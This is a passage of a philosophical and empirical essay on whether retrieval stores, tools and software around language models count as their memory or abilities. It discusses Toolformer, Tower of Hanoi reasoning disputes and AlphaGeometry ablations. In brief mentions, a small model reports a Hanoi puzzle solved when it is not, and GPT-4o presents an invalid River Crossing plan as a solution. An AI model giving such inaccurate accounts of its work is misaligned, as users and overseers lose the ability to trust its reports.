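Even where the database did supply the answer, it may not be the model's memory. Otto takes out his notebook because he wants to go to the museum, but GPT-3.5 never initiates a search. The app receives the question, searches the database, writes the prompt, calls the model and displays the reply. Smart and colleagues call this the agency problem. They ask why the app and its database should be parts of the model's extended memory, when the model could just as well be a part of the app.

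They consider whether Otto could have a friend, George, look things up in the notebook for him. If George acted on Otto's request, or watched him closely enough to anticipate what he needed, the notebook might still count as part of Otto's memory. The app does neither for the model. It responds to the user and finishes searching before the model receives any text.

The paper therefore concludes that Digital Andy is not an extended AI system in the sense that Otto is an extended person. A footnote attributes this view to Smart, the lead author, and adds that the three authors do not all agree on how much the agency problem matters, but it doesn't say who disagrees.

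One reason to disagree is that people sometimes remember things without deciding to. The smell of floor polish, for example, can bring back a school corridor. But that memory belongs to the whole person, not to the part of the brain that puts it into words, and the model in Digital Andy looks more like that part. The comparison therefore supports saying that the system has a memory, but not that the model does.

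The database passes the test of mutual manipulability for the system as a whole. Changing a paragraph can change the answer, and changing the question changes which paragraphs the app fetches. So there is a good case that the app, the database and the model form one mechanism for answering questions about Clark. Smart objects to treating the model as the owner of that mechanism. The paper obscures this a little because "Digital Andy" first means the model together with the retrieved text, which makes the retrieved paragraphs part of Digital Andy by definition, and later means the model alone.

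### When the model starts the search

Smart and colleagues expect a newer technique, active retrieval, to do better. The model makes a first attempt, then either answers from its weights or calls for a search, depending on how confident it was. Its confidence is measured by the probabilities it gave to its own words. This helps with redundancy, because the search happens only when the weights seem insufficient. It also helps with agency, because the search now depends on something the model did. It helps less with agency if a program outside the model reads the probabilities and starts a search whenever they fall below a threshold, because much of the initiative is then still outside the model.

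Today's tool-calling agents meet the condition more clearly, because the model writes the search request itself. The harness still has to carry out the request, and Smart also objected that the app stood between the database and the model. That part of the objection seems too strict, because Otto's hand also has to fetch the notebook.

It is less clear that agents consult their stored notes the way Otto does. Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, gave four OpenAI models, from GPT-5 nano to GPT-5.5, one tool for saving notes and another for searching them. A user planning a trip stated five requirements early in a six-turn conversation and asked for the full list at the end. The harness gave the model only the last four messages, so by then it could no longer see the early requirements. Without the tools or an instruction to restate every requirement at the end of each reply, the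 models recalled none of the five in any run. With the instruction alone, they recalled all five every time. With the tools alone, each model averaged between 3.6 and 4.8.

The models saved notes often, up to 17 in a run, but in each of the 20 runs they searched them only once, when the user asked for the list, as the prompt had told them to. In a later rerun, the smallest model sometimes saved notes and never searched them. Otto rarely acts without consulting his notebook when it would be relevant, and these agents fall well short of that standard. A different prompt might have made them search more often, so Khan and Lipizzi treat their scores as a lower bound.

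The experiment also shows that blaming a missed requirement on the model's "memory" would be misleading, because the store had kept every note. But a search returned at most eight notes, several of them duplicates, and the missing requirement sometimes ranked ninth or lower. When Khan and Lipizzi added a few lines of code that silently blocked duplicate notes, the averages rose to between 4.8 and 5.0 with the same models and search method. The models seldom searched, but when they did, they used every requirement the search returned, accepting what they found as Otto does.

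### A hundred microseconds

Khan and Lipizzi's main proposal turns the parity principle into an engineering test. Clark and Chalmers required a notebook to be constantly available and easy to consult, which Khan and Lipizzi read as a limit on how long access can take. A lookup takes about 100 microseconds in a data store inside the agent's own program and about 110 milliseconds in one reached over the internet, roughly a thousand times as long. A reasoning step, meaning one call to the model, takes about a second.

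Suppose that memory may take up at most a share $\beta$ of the agent's time. If a reasoning step takes $r$ seconds and a lookup takes $c$ seconds, then $f$ lookups per step take $fc$ out of a total of $r+fc$. Setting $fc=\beta(r+fc)$ and solving for $f$ gives the largest number of lookups the agent can afford per step:

$$f_{\max}=\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{r}{c}.$$

With $\beta=0.1$ and $r=1$, the local store allows about 950 lookups per step, counting the time to turn each query into a vector. A cloud database that also computes its vectors over the network allows 0.36 lookups per step, or roughly one every three steps. Khan and Lipizzi conclude that the local store can count as the agent's working memory, whereas the cloud database is a service the agent consults.

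To find out whether the store's speed affects results as well as waiting time, Khan and Lipizzi had GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini sort 24 security alerts, half of them reworded duplicates of earlier ones. Each model could see only its last four exchanges. Whenever it decided to investigate an alert, ordinary code first checked the store for an earlier investigation of the same incident. The checks were limited to 100 milliseconds per turn, and the code skipped any that didn't fit. Khan and Lipizzi then added delays to the store and counted how many of the 12 duplicates the models investigated again.

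| Delay added to each check | Checks that fitted | Repeats, GPT-5 nano | Repeats, GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 5 ms | 19 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 15 ms | 17 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 30 ms | 8–9 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| 50 ms | 4 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 110 ms | 0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

These are averages over five sets of alerts. For each model, the difference between no delay and 110 milliseconds has a p-value of 0.0079, the lowest possible when comparing five sets with five. The store's answers were equally good at every speed, and the delay harmed the results only by preventing checks.

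The design partly determined the result in the last row, because a check that takes 110 milliseconds can't fit into a limit of 100. Khan and Lipizzi therefore tried larger limits with GPT-5 nano. Even with 500 milliseconds per turn, the slow store left 1.6 repeats. They also tested the usual industry method of fetching the store's contents once at the start of each turn and putting them into the prompt. That left only 0.6 repeats for one model and 0.4 for the other, too close to zero to distinguish from chance. Apparently a slow store can serve an agent well if the agent needs to read it only once per turn. The remaining repeats may come from duplicates that arrive within a single turn, which a fetch at the start can't catch.

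Speed looks even less decisive as a test of what belongs to the agent. Khan and Lipizzi concede to Adams and Aizawa that no measurement of speed can show that a store is part of a thinker. They claim only that a fast store can do the job engineers already call working memory, and that it does so once the software consults it at every step. Their threshold also depends on how fast the thinker is. According to the formula, if a model took ten seconds per step instead of one, a store with a 110-millisecond lookup would allow about ten lookups per step instead of one. An engineer could therefore make a database part of an agent's working memory by slowing the agent down, which is odd, though Khan and Lipizzi accept it.

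Otto's notebook fails the test too, because finding a page takes seconds. Khan and Lipizzi respond that the notebook is extended long-term memory, which needn't be so fast. That classification is sensible, but it uses speed to separate two kinds of memory, so it doesn't explain what makes something memory instead of a tool.

Khan and Lipizzi's results also conflict with Smart's verdict. In the alert task, ordinary code made every lookup and the model requested none, so the store has the same agency problem as Digital Andy's database. Khan and Lipizzi still count it as extended working memory, because the check happens reliably before each action. In the trip task, the model did request the search, as Smart would want, but they decline to call that store working memory because the models consulted it so rarely. The two tests give opposite verdicts because Smart asks whether the store belongs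 to the model, while Khan and Lipizzi ask whether it belongs to the agent, which includes the code that does the checking.

### The conversation as the owner

Chalmers, who invented Otto with Clark, has since proposed an owner distinct from both the model and the software around it. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, a seminar at the Simons Foundation's Flatiron Institute, he argues that users talk to "virtual entities bound to conversation-based memory threads" rather than to abstract models or pieces of hardware.

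*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out his reasoning. The model is an abstract function, the same in every conversation and unchanged by any of them, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs fits it. The hardware is no better a candidate, because one reply may come from a server in New York and the next from Texas, while each server handles many conversations at once. A more promising candidate is a virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever machines. But a product can switch models partway through a conversation, as GPT-5's router did, and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing.

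Chalmers therefore settles on the thread. In a passage that Congdon quotes on a personal blog, Chalmers defines one instance as the successor of another if it receives that instance's conversation history as its context. A thread is a series of instances, each the successor of the one before. He compares this to the television series *Severance*, in which employees have a work self and a home self that share a body but no memories.

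He says that threads have "quasi-beliefs", but doesn't claim that they have minds. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something with the corresponding belief. By this standard, a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs about the size of the flat.

Beckmann and Butlin object that switching models disrupts a conversation more than Chalmers allows. As a model processes a conversation, it computes internal results for each word and uses them when producing later words. These results can include something like a plan. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the network represented "rabbit" before it began the line, which ended with "a starving rabbit". Suppose another model takes over after the words "His hunger". It receives the text but can't use the first model's internal results, so it must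 compute its own, and it may end the line with "a lifelong habit" instead. If the same model merely moves to another server, it recomputes nearly the same results and the plan survives. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a conversation which changes models probably contains several minds in succession.

This is a serious objection to anyone who identifies a mind with its internal states. Chalmers can partly avoid it, because quasi-beliefs depend on behaviour, and much of the behaviour survives the switch. Congdon suggests a harder case for both sides, in which two models take turns producing a conversation one word at a time. He expects the result to be coherent, though he hasn't tried it. Beckmann and Butlin's view seems to imply a new mind with every word, while Chalmers's view implies one thread whose next word depends heavily on which model produces it. The thread may well be what the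 user is talking to, but it doesn't explain why the line ends in "rabbit".

If the thread is the owner, the agency problem is much less serious. It no longer matters whether the model or the app started the search, since both were working on the same conversation. The 20 paragraphs that Digital Andy's app puts into the prompt can become part of the thread's memory if the app keeps them in the history it passes on. The other 7,911 stay outside it. Likewise, a calculator is a tool the thread uses, but its answer becomes part of the conversation. This is close to Trott's view that the pages a model opens belong to the system and the rest of the internet doesn't.

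It is harder to say whether a database that outlasts the conversation counts as memory. Suppose an assistant saves a user's nut allergy on Monday and looks it up in a new conversation on Tuesday. Tuesday's instance receives that one line but none of Monday's conversation, so under Chalmers's definition it seems to belong to a new thread, reading a note left by another. Otto's notebook was a better candidate for memory because the same person wrote and read it. Someone could loosen the definition so that a saved note is enough to continue a thread, but then two assistants that shared a database would start to count as one.

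*Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) takes almost the opposite view of stored memory. The model keeps nothing between calls, so any lasting identity an agent has must be reconstructed from external traces. The database would then be part of what makes Tuesday's assistant the same agent as Monday's. This is a stronger claim than Clark and Chalmers made for the notebook, since Otto would still be the same person if he lost it.

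In *This Is So Claude!*, Loi (2026) distinguishes which processes produced a reply from which entity, if any, the user was talking to. An engineer could trace a reply to its transcript, prompts, stored memory and tools without identifying the entity. Identifying the entity wouldn't by itself explain the reply either. If Tuesday's assistant recommends a walnut cake, calling that assistant a new thread doesn't show whether the note was missing, the search failed to find it, or the model received it but didn't use it.

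## Arithmetic and the Tower of Hanoi: the same model with and without a program to call

An experimenter can measure what a calculator contributes by taking it away and counting the correct answers again, which is easier than deciding whose memory a database is. Researchers at Meta ran this test in 2023, when language models were poor at arithmetic. Two years later, other researchers made the same kind of comparison with the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and disagreed about which of the two scores measured the model.

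### Teaching a model to call a calculator

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) started with GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6.7 billion weights. They wanted it to use five tools, including a calculator, a calendar and a search engine, without people having to write thousands of examples. For each tool, they wrote a prompt with a few sample calls and had GPT-J insert its own calls into ordinary web pages. A program then ran the calls.

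Many of the calls were useless, so Schick and colleagues kept a call only if its result made the text after it easier to predict. They measured this with the loss, a number that rises as the model gives a lower probability to the words that actually come next. Let $L^+$ be the loss when the model receives the call and its result. Let $L^-$ be the loss without the result, either with no call at all or with an unanswered call, whichever is lower. A call stayed in the text if

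$$L^- - L^+ \ge \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that they chose for each tool. On a page about the temperature of Venus, for example, GPT-J inserted a request for 735 / 499 just before the page gave the ratio. The calculator returned 1.47, which was also the next number on the page, and the loss fell by 1.59. On a page about hospital patients, GPT-J divided 85 patients by 23 per cent. The result, 3.70, had nothing to do with what followed, and the loss rose slightly.

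Schick and colleagues then trained GPT-J on the text with the surviving calls in it, and named the trained model Toolformer. They tested it on three collections of arithmetic word problems, with these percentages of correct answers:

| | ASDiv | SVAMP | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, the original model | 7.5 | 5.2 | 9.9 |
| GPT-J trained on the same pages without calls | 9.6 | 5.0 | 9.3 |
| Toolformer, calls disabled | 14.8 | 6.3 | 15.0 |
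| Toolformer, calls enabled | 40.4 | 29.4 | 44.0 |

Toolformer has the same weights whether calls are enabled or disabled, because Schick and colleagues disable calls by setting the probability of starting one to zero. The difference of 23 to 29 points between the two settings is therefore the effect of the tool. The effect of training on calls is the difference between Toolformer with calls disabled and the GPT-J trained on the same pages without calls. It is about 5 points on ASDiv and MAWPS and about 1 on SVAMP. Schick and colleagues suspect that the model learned some arithmetic from the worked sums in its training text.

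With calls enabled, Toolformer also beat GPT-3, which is about 25 times its size and scored between 10 and 20 per cent. Trott had this sort of result in mind when he objected to saying that "LLMs can do X".

The gain depends on the model as well as the tool. Schick and colleagues gave the same training to four smaller models from the GPT-2 family. The two smallest did about equally well with and without tools, though the search engine helped them somewhat. A clear benefit appeared only at around 775 million weights.

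The software also contributed, because Toolformer called the calculator on 97.9% of the arithmetic problems partly thanks to a loose rule for starting calls. Normally a model starts a call only if the marker that opens one is the most likely next piece of text. Schick and colleagues' software started a call whenever that marker was among the ten most likely. On Web Questions, a set of factual questions, the normal rule led to calls on 8.5% of the questions and a score of 19.3, barely above the 18.9 with no calls. The loose rule led to calls on every question and a score of 26.3, so nearly all of the benefit of search on this set depended on one software setting.

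It is also easy to credit the wrong tool. Toolformer did better than the other versions of GPT-J on questions about facts that change over time, mostly because of its search and question-answering tools. It called the calendar, which seems the obvious tool for such questions, on only 0.2% of them. A tool call also doesn't guarantee that the result affected the answer. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) tested six models that can call tools while examining images, and found that they often made calls without using the results.

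### A thousand moves without a mistake

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested "reasoning models", which are trained to write out long working before they answer, and withheld tools from them. One of the four puzzles they set was the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs, with $n$ disks stacked on the first in order of size, the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

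The number of moves roughly doubles with each extra disk. The largest disk can't move until all the others are out of the way on the middle peg. If $M_n$ is the smallest number of moves for $n$ disks, clearing the others away takes $M_{n-1}$ moves, moving the largest disk takes one, and putting the others back on top of it takes another $M_{n-1}$. So

$$M_n = 2M_{n-1}+1, \qquad M_1=1, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad M_n = 2^n-1.$$

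Three disks need 7 moves, and ten need 1,023. This argument also gives a method for solving the puzzle, which a programmer can write in a few lines of code that work for any number of disks.

Shojaee and colleagues asked the models for the complete list of moves in a single answer of up to 64,000 tokens (pieces of text often shorter than a word). A simulator checked every move, and solutions longer than necessary still counted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode on, solved five disks nearly every time. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks and scored almost zero with a few more.

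Shojaee and colleagues concluded that such models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities". In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took the result as further support for his long-standing view that these models can't reason reliably beyond what their training covered.

One of their own experiments fits this conclusion badly. They put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, and the models still failed at about the same number of disks. If the models had failed because they lacked a method, giving them one should have helped. The problem seems to have been in carrying out the method.

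### Did they run out of room?

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the test measured the models' ability to write out long lists of moves, not their reasoning. At about ten tokens per move, twelve disks take roughly 41,000 tokens and thirteen take 82,000, which is over the token limit. But the models failed well before thirteen disks. Lawsen originally put the limit at six or seven disks, assuming that models write out the whole list again at every step, and corrected this after commenters pointed out that they don't.

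In Lawsen's revised explanation, the models chose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." Some failures were probably early stops like this, which a program that only checks for a complete list can't distinguish from mistakes.

Stopping early doesn't explain an illegal move, though. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues reported that the first error typically came at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models for the whole solution at once, and found no truncated answers. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of such a mistake from a small model, Qwen3-4B. With seven disks, the model made 22 correct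 moves, then put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. At move 63 it reported the puzzle solved, although the solution needs at least 127 moves.

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, offer a better explanation for the sudden collapse. If a model gets each move right with probability $p$, independently of the others, its chance of a perfect solution is

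$$P_n = p^{\,2^n-1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P_{n+1} = p\,P_n^2.$$

Each extra disk roughly squares the chance of success. A model that gets each move right 99.99% of the time has only a 44% chance of making all 8,191 moves for thirteen disks correctly.

This fits one of Apple's results well. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle 18.2% of the time, which corresponds to about 99.3% accuracy per move. At that accuracy, the formula predicts a success rate of about 3% for nine disks and 0.1% for ten, and R1's performance collapsed at nine. A small, constant error rate per move can therefore look like a sudden loss of ability as disks are added.

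A steady error rate doesn't fully explain Claude 3.7 Sonnet's mistakes. With a steady rate, the first mistake should come after about the same number of moves however tall the tower is. The model made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve disks and after move 100 with ten, so it was apparently less accurate per move on the taller tower.

### Letting something else run the program

Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that would print the solution for fifteen disks, instead of listing all 32,767 moves. The models did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen acknowledges running too few trials for firm statistics.

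Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn’t an Illusion*, did a fuller comparison with two DeepSeek and two Qwen models. They tested each one on its own, with a Python interpreter, and in a third condition where the model wrote code and then had to work out for itself what the code would do. These are DeepSeek-R1's successes out of five attempts:

| Number of disks | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
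| Model lists the moves | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model writes code and works through it itself | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model writes code and Python runs it | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With Python, the other three models also succeeded in all five attempts at every size. Without it, they failed every attempt from nine disks up. Five attempts are few, and the prompts differed between conditions, but a difference this large and consistent is unlikely to be luck. Writing code made little difference unless something other than the model ran it.

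The results for Blocks World, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, are more informative about the models. With Python, DeepSeek-R1 and the reasoning version of Qwen 3 scored five out of five, ordinary Qwen 3 scored two, and DeepSeek-V3 scored one. As expected, each model's score was the same with three blocks as with thirteen, because a correct program works for any number of blocks and a wrong one usually fails at every size. When Python carries out the moves, the score mostly measures whether the model chose a correct method.

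Some of Song and colleagues' results are questionable. In River Crossing, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat without any actor being left with someone else's agent. Lawsen pointed out that Apple's versions with six or more pairs and a boat for three have no solution, and Shojaee and colleagues later dropped them. Song and colleagues say they kept Apple's boat sizes, yet they report that DeepSeek-R1 solved seven to thirteen pairs four times out of five. Either the boat was larger or their checker accepted wrong answers. In Checker Jumping, where two rows of checkers have to swap places, every model scored zero at every size, even with Python. Perhaps none found a method, or there may have been a problem with the format of the answers.

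### One move at a time

Software can also help a model through a long solution without an interpreter. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, put the strategy in the prompt and asked for only one move per call. The model received the current position and returned a move and the new position, which the software passed to a fresh call. With up to twelve disks, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong no more than 8% of the time on any step.

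An 8% error rate would ruin a solution of 4,095 moves, but the software can ask for each move several times and take a vote. Suppose it keeps asking until one answer is $k$ votes ahead. If the votes are independent, and all the wrong ones agree with each other, the chance of accepting a wrong move is

$$\frac{1}{1+(0.92/0.08)^k}.$$

This is about 1 in 1,500 for a lead of three votes and 1 in 2.3 million for a lead of six. According to Pushkin and Abbé, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used this kind of voting in 2025 to solve the Tower of Hanoi (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*).

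Voting stops working if the model is wrong more than half the time on some step, because more votes then make the wrong answer more likely to win. Pushkin and Abbé found such steps in Checker Jumping. In the hardest positions, o4-mini tended to drop a red checker when copying a long row of them, while GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one. When the software also had the models look eight moves ahead and combined the overlapping predictions, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with thirteen checkers a side, and GPT-5.2 solved 80% with seventeen, which takes 323 moves. OpenAI has since released newer models, which may well do better.

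Pushkin and Abbé describe this as testing the models' native abilities, because they allowed no external tools. But the software kept track of the position, started every call and counted the votes, whereas Apple had required the model to do all of its own bookkeeping in one long answer. The weights still produced every move, so this setup falls between the bare model and a model that hands the work to Python.

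Language models were still unreliable at exact work without tools in 2026. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) estimates that accuracy falls to one half after about 20 steps on tasks where the model must track a changing state exactly, and recommends checking such work with tools. Its plain-language summary puts the threshold at 19 to 31 steps, depending on the case. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made a hundred correct moves with ten disks, which suggests that each step in the Tower of Hanoi is easier than a step in those tasks, perhaps because the moves follow a regular pattern.

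### What a correct program proves

Lawsen argues that a model that writes a correct program for fifteen disks has solved the puzzle, and that listing the moves is clerical work. A programmer who made a mistake at move 400 could still know how to solve the Tower of Hanoi. This is a good argument about choosing a method. Shojaee and colleagues answer that standard programs for these puzzles were probably in the training data, so the model may have remembered the method instead of finding it. The method would still be correct, but the program would be weaker evidence that the model could solve an unfamiliar puzzle.

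Shojaee and colleagues compare using an interpreter to using software in an exam on integration by hand. The teacher already has the answer and wants to know whether the student can do the working. The comparison is right for the claim that a model can carry out a long procedure unaided, because the interpreter supplies the reliable execution that the test was meant to measure. Song and colleagues' models couldn't run their own code past seven disks. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found a related failure on 1,679 competition-level mathematics problems where code helps but isn't enough. Even when models ran the right code correctly, they treated its output as a substitute for reasoning and gave solutions without a coherent justification.

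Both sides claimed too much. The illegal moves at step 40 are still failures, despite Lawsen's programs. But DeepSeek-R1 failed every attempt to list the moves for nine disks and wrote a working program every time. So for this puzzle at least, a model can write a correct program even if it can't reliably follow a sequence of steps, though Shojaee and colleagues ask how such a model could be expected to write complex code.

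Someone who only wants the puzzle solved can ignore this dispute and give the model Python. Removing the model and keeping the tool is an informative test in olympiad geometry, but we would learn little from it here, because an interpreter can't solve the puzzle without a program. An interpreter will also run a bad program as written. Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4o and o4-mini Python and a River Crossing puzzle with twenty pairs and a boat for four. Both models started with a flawed plan. GPT-4o ran its plan and presented the invalid result as a solution, while o4-mini used Python to test its plan, found the mistake and switched to a method that worked. This was a single comparison, but it shows that a model can use the same tool either to carry out a plan or to check it.

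Small error rates still compound when agents can run programs. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) tested six models on long command-line tasks divided into segments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average segment 88% of the time and GLM-5.3-Flash 74%. Over six segments, those rates fell to 47% and 16%.

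## Olympiad geometry: what remains when the language model is taken out

Researchers have tested language models without a Python interpreter. In olympiad geometry they can instead remove the language model and test the rest of the system, because it is a program that can prove theorems by itself. The best-known example is AlphaGeometry, from Google DeepMind. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. The average gold medallist scores the equivalent of 25.9 on the same problems.

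### A point that isn't in the diagram

AlphaGeometry includes a symbolic engine, an ordinary program that deduces new facts from those given in a problem. It applies rules of the form "if X, then Y" to points, lines and circles, and does algebra on angles, ratios and distances. It alternates between the rules and the algebra until it has proved the theorem or can deduce nothing more, which usually takes between a few seconds and a few minutes.

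Many olympiad proofs use a point that isn't in the problem statement, and the engine can't introduce one. When the engine gets stuck, a small language model generates a line of text describing a new point. The engine adds the point to the diagram and tries again, and the cycle can repeat up to 16 times.

Trinh and colleagues illustrate this with a triangle ABC in which AB = AC. The task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal.

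1. The engine deduces what it can from AB = AC and finds no proof.
2. The language model proposes a point D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine now has BD = DC. Triangles ABD and ACD also share the side AD, so all three pairs of sides match and the triangles are congruent. Angle ABD therefore equals angle ACD.
4. D lies on the line BC, so these are the angles at B and C in the original triangle.

The engine needs the extra point D only because of its particular rules. The ancient geometer Pappus proved the same theorem without an extra point, by comparing the triangle with its mirror image. So how much a model can contribute by suggesting points depends on what the engine can't prove without them.

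The model's training data came from the engine too. Trinh and colleagues generated random diagrams, had the engine deduce everything it could, and traced each conclusion back to the facts behind it. When a proof relied on points that the conclusion didn't involve, those points became examples of useful additions. This produced 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which had added points. The model has only 151 million weights and was trained only on this geometric text, so it is one of the few recent systems that would count as a language model even in Linzen's narrow sense.

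### Eleven more problems

Trinh and colleagues tested several versions of the system on the 30 problems:

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Deduction rules only | 7 |
| Deduction rules, with hand-written rules for adding points | 9 |
| Full engine (deduction rules and algebra) | 14 |
| Full engine, with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Full engine, with hand-written rules for adding points | 18 |
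| Full engine, with AlphaGeometry's own model | 25 |

The engine solved 14 problems alone and 25 with the language model. The gain depended on which model was used, since GPT-4, which is far larger, added only one problem. AlphaGeometry's model was trained on the engine's own proofs, and when Trinh and colleagues trained it only on the proofs with added points, the system's score fell to 21.

The hand-written rules are instructions such as "if OA and OB are equal and perpendicular, extend AO to a point C at the same distance from O". With them, the weaker engine solved two more problems and the stronger one solved four more, so the benefit of the same rules depends on the engine. The gap between the rules and the model also depends on the problems. On a larger set of 231 problems, most of them easier, the engine with hand-written rules solved 92.2% and AlphaGeometry solved 98.7%.

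Crediting the 11 problems to the model also leaves out the software that searches through its suggestions. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of how much that software matters. The new engine solved 16 of 50 IMO problems alone, and the complete system solved 42. When the engine received only the model's single most likely suggestion each time, with no search, it solved two of the 26 additional problems. With 32 varied suggestions, it solved nine of them. With the original AlphaGeometry's setup, which searches through combinations of suggestions, the new system solved 38 of the 50. The complete system's search also runs several models side by side and lets them share facts the engine has proved.

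### The same triangle in coordinates

Wu's method, an older approach that Wu Wen-Tsün published in 1978, doesn't need added points. It turns a geometry problem into equations about coordinates and systematically eliminates the variables.

The triangle is a simple example. Put B at $(0,0)$, C at $(c,0)$ and A at $(x,y)$. The assumption AB = AC means that $x^2+y^2=(x-c)^2+y^2$, which simplifies to $h=0$, where

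$$h = c(2x-c).$$

The angles at B and C are equal if $y/x = y/(c-x)$, which simplifies to $g=0$, where

$$g = y(2x-c).$$

Since $c\,g = y\,h$, $g$ must be zero whenever $h$ is, unless $c=0$, in which case B and C are the same point and there is no triangle. The proof doesn't use a midpoint.

Trinh and colleagues had reported that Wu's method solved ten of the 30 problems, with up to 48 hours allowed for each. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, ran it again on a laptop with different software and a limit of five minutes per problem, and solved 15. Fourteen of those took less than five seconds each. Four of the 30 problems couldn't be expressed in the software, so the method solved 15 of the 26 it could be tried on.

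Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine, without the language model, together solved 21 problems. Wu's method and the complete AlphaGeometry together solved 27. Only the version with the language model solved the six additional problems, so Wu's method also solves the other five of the 11 problems that the model had added.

This result is weaker than the title suggests, because 21 is still four short of AlphaGeometry and a little below the average silver medallist's 22.9. Wu's method also doesn't produce a proof that a person can follow. Its page of polynomials is enough to establish that a theorem is true, but it would be a poor substitute for a solution that a marker has to read. The coach of the US olympiad team recommended full marks for AlphaGeometry's solutions to the 2000 and 2015 problems.

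### Points chosen at random

A more direct test is to keep the cycle of adding points and replace the model with something simpler. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) does this with HAGeo, a system with no neural network. HAGeo calculates coordinates for the diagram and looks for coincidences, such as three lines meeting at one point or a midpoint lying on a circle. In each attempt it picks a few of these points, adds them and runs the engine.

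HAGeo solved 28 of the 30 problems. When Duan and colleagues added points at random instead, the system still solved 25, as many as Trinh and colleagues had reported for AlphaGeometry. Duan and colleagues put AlphaGeometry's score at 24, because its proof of a 2020 problem assumes without justification that three points lie on one line.

The result with random guessing most weakens the case for crediting the language model. Trinh and colleagues compared their model with hand-written rules and with GPT-4, but not with random guessing. The 11 extra problems solved with their model could therefore be due partly to choosing good points and partly to trying a great many.

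The two systems use different engines as well as different sources of added points. On the same machine, HAGeo's engine took 1.75 seconds on average, while AlphaGeometry's took 42.77. HAGeo's engine can also handle two points with different definitions that turn out to be the same point, which AlphaGeometry's can't. Without any added points, HAGeo's engine solved 15 problems, one more than AlphaGeometry's, but its advantages may well matter more over thousands of attempts. Duan and colleagues didn't test AlphaGeometry's language model with HAGeo's engine, which would have separated the effect of the engine from the effect of where the points come from.

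HAGeo beat AlphaGeometry even though it was allowed fewer attempts. It had 4,096 per problem, while AlphaGeometry's published settings (512 partial solutions, 32 suggestions for each, 16 rounds) allow about 250,000. HAGeo also had fewer processors, 64 compared with the 10,000 that AlphaGeometry shared across the problems.

Duan and colleagues also built a harder set of 409 problems. AlphaGeometry solved 177 of them, adding points at random solved 204, and HAGeo solved 263. To fit AlphaGeometry onto one 64-core machine with a single graphics processor, they had it keep 16 partial solutions instead of 512. Trinh and colleagues had found that keeping only eight reduced its score on the original 30 problems from 25 to 21, so the full system would probably have solved more than 177.

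The comparison between HAGeo and random points is much cleaner, because both used the same engine and 2,048 attempts. HAGeo, which chooses points by their geometric properties, solved 59 more problems than random points did, while quadrupling the number of random attempts added only 14. Knowing which points to add therefore helps a lot, but that knowledge can come from a short list of rules instead of a network's weights.

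Before the proving started, each problem had to be translated from ordinary language into the engine's notation, and Duan and colleagues still used a language model, GPT-4o, for the first draft. Fewer than 20% of the problems got through the automatic conversion and a numerical check, and people had to revise the rest by hand.

### Contribution and necessity

If $\Phi(S)$ is the score of a system $S$, and $S_{-i}$ is the same system without part $i$, an ablation measures that part's contribution to $S$:

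$$\Delta_i = \Phi(S)-\Phi(S_{-i}).$$

Taking the language model out of AlphaGeometry reduces the number of problems it solves from 25 to 14, a difference of 11. The claim that the model is necessary is much stronger, because it covers every system that could do the task, and a single system that does as well without a language model would refute it.

HAGeo refutes it for these 30 problems, but $\Delta_i$ for AlphaGeometry's model is still 11, or 10 if we leave out the faulty proof. When AlphaGeometry solved the third problem from 2015, it used three added points, and the language model proposed all three. The model supplied those points even if another program might have found them, just as Inga read the address in her notebook even if she could have remembered it.

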